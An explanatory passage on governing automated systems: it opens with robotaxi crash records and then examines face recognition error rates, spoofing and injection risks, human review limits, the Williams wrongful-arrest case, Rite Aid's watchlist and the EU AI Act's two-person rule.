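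In one crash, the comparison with a human driver is in dispute. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and she had minor injuries. Waymo says that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its model. The model compares reactions only from the moment the child appeared, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would already have been going slower past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near the school, and the NTSB has opened its own investigation, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

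Tesla's record is much shorter. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports that NHTSA data released on 16 November list eight Cybercab crashes, four of them without a driver. The driverless ones were minor bumps at under 8 km/h. In the other four, a person was supervising the car, and one happened at 85 km/h. Tesla withheld its descriptions of those four as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell whether the software or the supervisor failed. NHTSA is also considering a petition, recorded in its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

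Deaths are too rare to settle the question quickly. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below that average. The invented fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need more than four years to do that, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

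## Biometrics: unlocking an account and searching for a face

Unlike a driverless car, a face recognition system usually leaves time for a person to check its decisions, but most people are worse at comparing strangers' faces than they expect.

A biometric system recognises people by their bodies or behaviour, such as their faces, fingerprints or typing speed. Verification checks whether somebody is who they claim to be, as when a bank's app compares a customer's face with the photo on file. Identification looks for an unknown person among many records, as when police search mugshots. The bank's customer knows about the comparison and wants it to succeed, while the people in the mugshots don't know about the search. A verification error locks out a customer or lets in a thief, while an identification error can send police to the wrong house.

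### Two error rates and a threshold

Face recognition software turns each image into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It then calculates a similarity score for two templates and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

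Raising the threshold means accepting fewer impostors but rejecting more real customers. Suppose a bank's app, at a threshold of 60 out of 100, accepts one impostor in 1,000 and rejects 0.5% of real customers. At 70, it might accept one impostor in 10,000 but reject 2% of real customers. Changing the threshold can't lower both rates, though better images or a better model could. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many real customers to inconvenience to stop one impostor, so the approval record should include the threshold.

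NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which apply to US federal agencies, limit both rates. When somebody opens an account, a one-to-one comparison must have a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most one in 100. No demographic group's results may be more than 25% worse than those of the whole population. For later logins, NIST applies the same false match limit to every group and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. The bank's 2% false non-match rate therefore meets the recommendation for logins but exceeds the limit for opening accounts. The earlier limit on false matches was one in 1,000, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

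### The queue behind the login

Suppose the bank's customers log in a million times a day, and 2% of these logins still fail after the customer has tried again. That sends 20,000 honest people a day to the fallback, which at this bank is a help desk. If 1,000 impostors also try, the software accepts about one every ten days and refuses the rest. They join the same queue:

impostors' share of the queue = 1,000 / (20,000 + 1,000) ≈ 5%

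Impostors made only 0.1% of the original login attempts, so they are almost 50 times as common in the queue. If the bank halved its false non-match rate, the queue would shrink to about 11,000 people, and 9% of them would be impostors. An attacker who thinks the help desk is easier to fool can also fail the face check on purpose.

The help desk therefore needs its own threat model. Its staff deal with far fewer people than the software does, but a much larger share of those people are thieves.

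### How well people match faces

Suppose the help desk compares each caller's face on camera with the photo on file. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office on a similar task. Each officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on the screen showed the student at their desk. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

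At the same error rates, the bank's help desk would let in 140 impostors a day and turn away 1,200 honest customers. The comparison with the software is a little unfair, because the software's rate of one in 10,000 is for impostors who make no effort to look like the customer. In the passport study, the researchers chose the most similar face for each fraudulent photo. But they chose from only 17 people of the same sex, and a real impostor can search among more. The valid photos were also only a few days old, while a real passport photo may be nine years old.

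The officers averaged more than eight years in the job, but the experienced ones did no better than the new ones. The officers scored 79% on a standard face-matching test, about the same as the general public. Almost all had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't improve with practice because they rarely find out whether they were right.

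Working conditions can make face matching less accurate. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites studies in which people had error rates of up to 20% with good photos, and got worse at spotting impostors during a long session or under time pressure. *Face matching in a long task: enforced rest and desk-switching cannot maintain identification accuracy* found that neither breaks nor a change of desk maintained accuracy.

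Some of the Sydney officers made no mistakes on a test, while others got fewer than 70% right on tasks where guessing would give 50%. The bank could therefore test applicants and hire the best, which the study suggests would help more than the usual training. It could then add known impostors to their work, as the hospital does with wrongly marked letters, and tell staff each time whether they were right. NIST requires yearly tests for people who compare faces when somebody opens an account, and wants their training to cover relatives, twins and other lookalikes.

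### What the help desk should check instead

Even a very good face-matcher is a weak last defence, so the help desk should rely on something other than the caller's face. Security questions are a poor choice, because a thief can buy or look up the answers. NIST forbids using them to verify identity when somebody opens an account. It is better to ask for approval from another device the customer has already registered, or to send a code to an address the bank has confirmed.

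An attacker may also trick an honest person into helping. NIST gives the example of somebody who sends identity documents to a fraudster posing as an employer. The documents and the face are then genuine, so staff who check only those will find nothing wrong. Asking customers what they think they are approving may help.

Employees are another threat, because someone who can reset any account is worth bribing. The bank could require a second employee for valuable accounts and review how often each employee overrides a failed check. After every reset, it should notify the customer at an address the caller can't change during the call. It could also block large transfers for a day, so the real customer has time to object.

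### Eight places to attack

The bank's team still has to examine the software. In 2001 the IBM researchers Ratha, Connell and Bolle described eight points where somebody could attack a biometric system. Their list follows the data from the sensor to the application, so it works well alongside the diagram in a threat model.

| Point of attack | What an attacker might do to the bank's app |
|---|---|
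| Sensor | Hold up a photo of the customer or wear a mask |
| Channel from sensor to feature extractor | Replace the camera's video with a recording or a deepfake |
| Feature extractor | Install a program that produces chosen features whatever the camera sees |
| Channel from feature extractor to matcher | Swap the customer's features for others on the way |
| Matcher | Alter the program so that it always returns a high score |
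| Database of templates | Replace the customer's template with the attacker's own |
| Channel from database to matcher | Change the template on its way to the comparison |
| Channel from matcher to application | Turn "no match" into "match" |

*Enhanced Secure Algorithm for Fingerprint Recognition* groups the attacks on the four channels together as "replay" attacks, since the attacker can send data captured earlier. *Evaluation of direct attacks to fingerprint verification systems* (2022) separates the sensor from the other seven points, because a person with a fake finger doesn't need to know how the system works. Attacks on the other points take some inside knowledge and usually physical access to a component. Getting that access was an obstacle when the sensor was bolted to an office door, but an attacker who runs the bank's app on their own phone already has access to the camera and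 everything connected to it.

Gomez-Barrero (2025) explains in *Impersonation Attacks on Biometric Systems* that researchers have rebuilt usable images from unprotected templates, which people used to believe revealed nothing about the face or finger they came from. A thief who copies the template database could therefore make fakes to show to the sensor, and a customer can't change a face the way they change a password. For this and other reasons, NIST prefers the comparison to take place on the user's own device, where a successful attack is less likely to affect everyone.

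The list omits the help desk and enrolment, when the bank first links a face to a name. Somebody who opens an account with a forged passport containing their own photo will match at every later login.

### Fakes in front of the camera

In a presentation attack, someone tries to fool the sensor with a photo, a mask or a fake finger. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test defences against these attacks. A laboratory makes several kinds of fake, presents each kind many times and counts how often the system accepts one. It also counts how often the system mistakes a real person for a fake, because a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack but be useless.

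The laboratory has to report the results for each kind of fake separately. Suppose it tries ten kinds, 15 times each, and the system accepts one kind of mask ten times and rejects all the other attempts. The average success rate is under 7%, but an attacker with that mask would succeed two times out of three.

The standard explains how to measure these rates but sets no acceptable limits. NIST requires systems for opening accounts remotely to accept fewer than 7% of such attacks. For logins, NIST only recommends this limit, but systems that use faces must have some form of attack detection. A laboratory needs about 42 attempts with no successes to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 7%, so a certificate based on ten attempts is weak evidence that a system meets the limit.

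The number of attempts a user gets also matters. NIST allows up to ten consecutive failures before a system with this detection must impose a delay. If a fake had a 7% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 52% in ten attempts and about 20% in three. In practice, a mask that fails once may fail every time, but a bank still has good reason to allow fewer than ten attempts, even if that means longer waits for the help desk.

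NIST's guidelines also limit the damage by letting a face unlock an account only together with a physical item, such as the customer's phone. The attacker therefore needs both the mask and the phone. Services must also offer a method that doesn't use biometrics, and they may not use a customer's voice to unlock an account.

Suppliers often publish impressive results from tests they paid for. In 2023 NIST published its own test of 82 programs that detect presentation attacks in ordinary images and video. Some could catch two or three kinds of fake, but none caught them all. Both the programs and the fakes have probably improved since then, but a buyer should still ask which kinds of fake an independent laboratory tested the program against, and when.

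### Video that never passed through the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker sends false images to the software without showing anything to the camera. For example, another program on the phone may supply a deepfake, which the app processes as live video. Unlike a mask, an injected video doesn't have to look right under real light and through a real lens.

A good result in a presentation test is therefore weak evidence that a system resists injection, which Biometric Update described in 2022 as beyond the scope of most such tests. The European standards body CEN has since published a separate test method for injection, CEN/TS 18099, and ISO has been working on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. NHIMG, a website about identity security, calls the difference a governance gap, because a control can look complete on paper when nobody has tested one way around it. The bank's risk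 register should list presentation and injection attacks separately, each with its own test result.

When someone opens an account remotely, NIST now requires the service checking their identity to use technical controls, such as a check for a virtual camera, that make it more likely the images came from a real sensor. The service must also analyse the images for signs of forgery, test its tools on known fakes and record how many they miss. A bank or other organisation that relies on the service can ask for those figures, but NIST sets no maximum, so the organisation has to choose its own limit.

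If an employee handles the application by video call, NIST requires random prompts, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. These prompts may expose a deepfake today, but the bank should retest them regularly because deepfake tools keep improving. CLR Labs, an independent laboratory that tests these systems, warns in Biometric Update's *CLR Labs compares biometric spoof evaluations, urges attention to injection attacks* that attackers can also inject false identity documents. If the bank protects only the selfie, attackers can easily target the document check instead.

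Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, published criteria for the new version in 2026. A certificate under the previous version may not cover injection attacks.

### Searching for a face

An error rate that works well for logins can be useless for a search, because the software compares the face with everyone in the gallery, the collection of photos it searches. Suppose the gallery has 100,000 people and the false match rate is one in 100,000 per comparison, ten times better than NIST requires for a login. If the person in the image isn't in the gallery and the comparisons are independent, then

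chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

With a million people in the gallery, a false match would be almost certain, and the average search would return ten.

Real comparisons aren't independent. A blurry image may resemble dozens of people while a sharp one resembles nobody, so the false matches may be concentrated in fewer searches, and also among people of a particular age or race. The police therefore need results from tests that used images as poor as their own and a gallery of about the same size and make-up.

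When services search their records to see whether somebody already has an account, NIST allows a false match in at most one search in 1,000. With 100,000 people on file, that requires a false match rate of about one in 100 million per comparison. NIST also wants the test gallery to be at least 90% as large as the real one, and forbids a service from refusing anyone until a person has reviewed the match.

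Some police software lists the most similar faces without applying a threshold. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, every name on the list is wrong, however good the software is.

#### The person who checks the list

A human reviewer has a harder job here than at the passport desk, because the software has already picked out the people who look most like the suspect. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested people on this task with real passport photos and lists from a commercial product. Untrained participants got more than half of the lists wrong. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better than students.

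Suppose the software includes the right person in its list 90% of the time when that person is in the gallery. If reviewers get half the lists wrong, the complete system finds the right person only about 45% of the time. The supplier's 90% figure may be accurate, but it covers only the software.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 somebody stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Detroit police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police for a face search, which returned an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. Williams had been nowhere near the shop, but in January 2020 Detroit police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours.

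*Williams v. City of Detroit*, by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented Williams, describes what happened between the search and the arrest. Police put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She picked him, though she had seen only the same poor video and not the theft itself. A detective then asked a magistrate for an arrest warrant without disclosing facts that showed how unreliable the search and the line-up were.

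The case had a match, a witness and a magistrate's approval, but the witness's choice added almost no evidence because she and the software had relied on the same video. Even somebody who had seen the thief might have picked Williams, because the software had selected him for his resemblance to the thief.

Detroit had no policy on face recognition when police ran the search. Under a 2019 policy, quoted by the ACLU of Maryland, a result was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification. Despite that warning, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was heavily pregnant, although the culprit had not been visibly pregnant. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) counts at least three publicly known wrongful arrests of this kind in the city.

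#### What Detroit changed

In June 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit without admitting liability. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports that it agreed to pay him $300,000. The new rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

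- **Serious crimes only.** Police may search for a face only when investigating certain violent crimes or the most serious kind of home invasion. Shoplifting no longer qualifies.
- **Usable images.** An examiner must reject an image that is too poor to search.
- **Three signatures.** Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead.
- **Independent evidence.** Police can't arrest anyone, or ask for a warrant, on the strength of a match and a line-up alone. They need additional reliable evidence, such as phone location data or DNA.
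- **Disclosure.** The report that accompanies a warrant request must include the original image, any changes to it and anything that makes the result less reliable.

The report must also give the number of other photos of the same person in the database. If the database has six photos of a man and only the oldest resembles the suspect, that is a reason to doubt the match.

The requirement for independent evidence probably does the most good, because all three signatories look at the same pair of faces, and if the resemblance is strong, all three may be wrong. Phone records showing that the suspect was in another city don't depend on the resemblance.

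The settlement also includes enforcement, which the 2019 warning lacked. The police agreed to audit cases back to 2017 and tell prosecutors about arrests that lacked independent evidence. For four years, the city can't weaken the protections and the court can enforce them. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the rules the best in the country, though the group still considers any police use of the technology deeply problematic.

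### Rite Aid's watchlist

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of earlier crimes. The software produced many false matches. When it reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them, accuse them in front of their family or call the police, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*.

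The company could have foreseen the problem with a rough calculation. Suppose a shop has 1,000 visitors a day, a watchlist of 10,000 people and a false match rate of one in a million per comparison. Each innocent visitor has about a 1% chance of setting off an alert, so the shop gets about ten false alerts a day. If the software also correctly recognises one person on the list, only one alert in 11 is right. Supermarket News reports that Rite Aid's list was longer, with tens of thousands of people.

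In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, announced a settlement with Rite Aid. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested, or even asked about, the accuracy of its facial recognition software before using it. It also alleged that Rite Aid had used poor images, trained staff badly and never tracked how many alerts were false. A later version of the software let employees report a "bad match", which the company required but didn't enforce. According to the complaint, Black, Asian, Latino and female customers were at greater risk of a false match.

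Under the settlement, Rite Aid had to stop using face recognition for five years and set up a monitoring programme before using it again for certain purposes, according to Inside Privacy. The company had apparently approved the system for use in hundreds of shops without an accuracy figure. An approver could have asked for a month of silent evaluation, as Duke does for medical models, and seen how many alerts were false before staff accused any customers.

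### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a special rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems of this kind, the rule has been postponed to December 2027.

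EU or national law can drop this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum uses if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these uses can lead to detention or deportation, so a country that drops the requirement should say what replaces the second person.

Two reviewers are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, a quarter get past both. If the same resemblances fool them both, closer to half do. The second reviewer therefore shouldn't know what the first decided, and the deployer should test the pair together. The rule also doesn't require either reviewer to look at anything except the faces.

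Other parts of the Act restrict police further. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the software's output. Searching recorded images for a suspect generally requires permission from a court or another authority, although the first search to identify a possible suspect can be exempt. The Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, they normally need permission beforehand.

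The Act regulates verification much more lightly. Its list of high-risk biometric systems leaves out those whose only purpose is to confirm that somebody is who they claim to be, so the two-person rule doesn't apply to the bank's login. This makes sense, since nobody could review a million logins a day, and a customer who fails the check can log in another way. But if the bank starts comparing every visitor's face with a list of suspected fraudsters, it is doing identification and needs a new approval, even if it uses the same camera and software.

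### Who approves each use, and what a person checks

No single law or standard assigns the approvals this way, but the following division fits the harms involved.

| Use | Who should approve it | What a person must check independently |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | The executive who answers for both fraud and locked-out customers | Nothing at an ordinary login. After a failure, a registered device or confirmed address |
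| Opening an account | The same executive, after an outside test for both fakes and injection | Any refusal based on a possible duplicate, using documents and account history |
| Watchlist in a shop | The board, after a silent evaluation, and only where the law allows it | Why the person is on the list, and what they have done on this visit |
| Police search of a still image | A civilian body outside the police, under rules set by law | Evidence of involvement that doesn't come from the face |
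| Live police search in public | Lawmakers for the general power, and a judge for each operation | The person's identity, before any arrest |

One executive should be responsible for both kinds of login error, because a head of security judged only on fraud will keep raising the threshold, while a head of customer service will keep lowering it.

Police forces should not approve their own searches, because they benefit from solving the case while a false match harms somebody else. Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian body, approved the city's new rules. The board can judge the general policy but not each investigation, so a supervisor and a magistrate still have to examine the evidence in each case.

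In all these uses, a check is independent only if it could contradict the match even when the two faces look alike. Before asking for a warrant, the detective could list the evidence against the suspect, leaving out the match and any line-up based on it. In Williams's case, the detective would have had no evidence to list.
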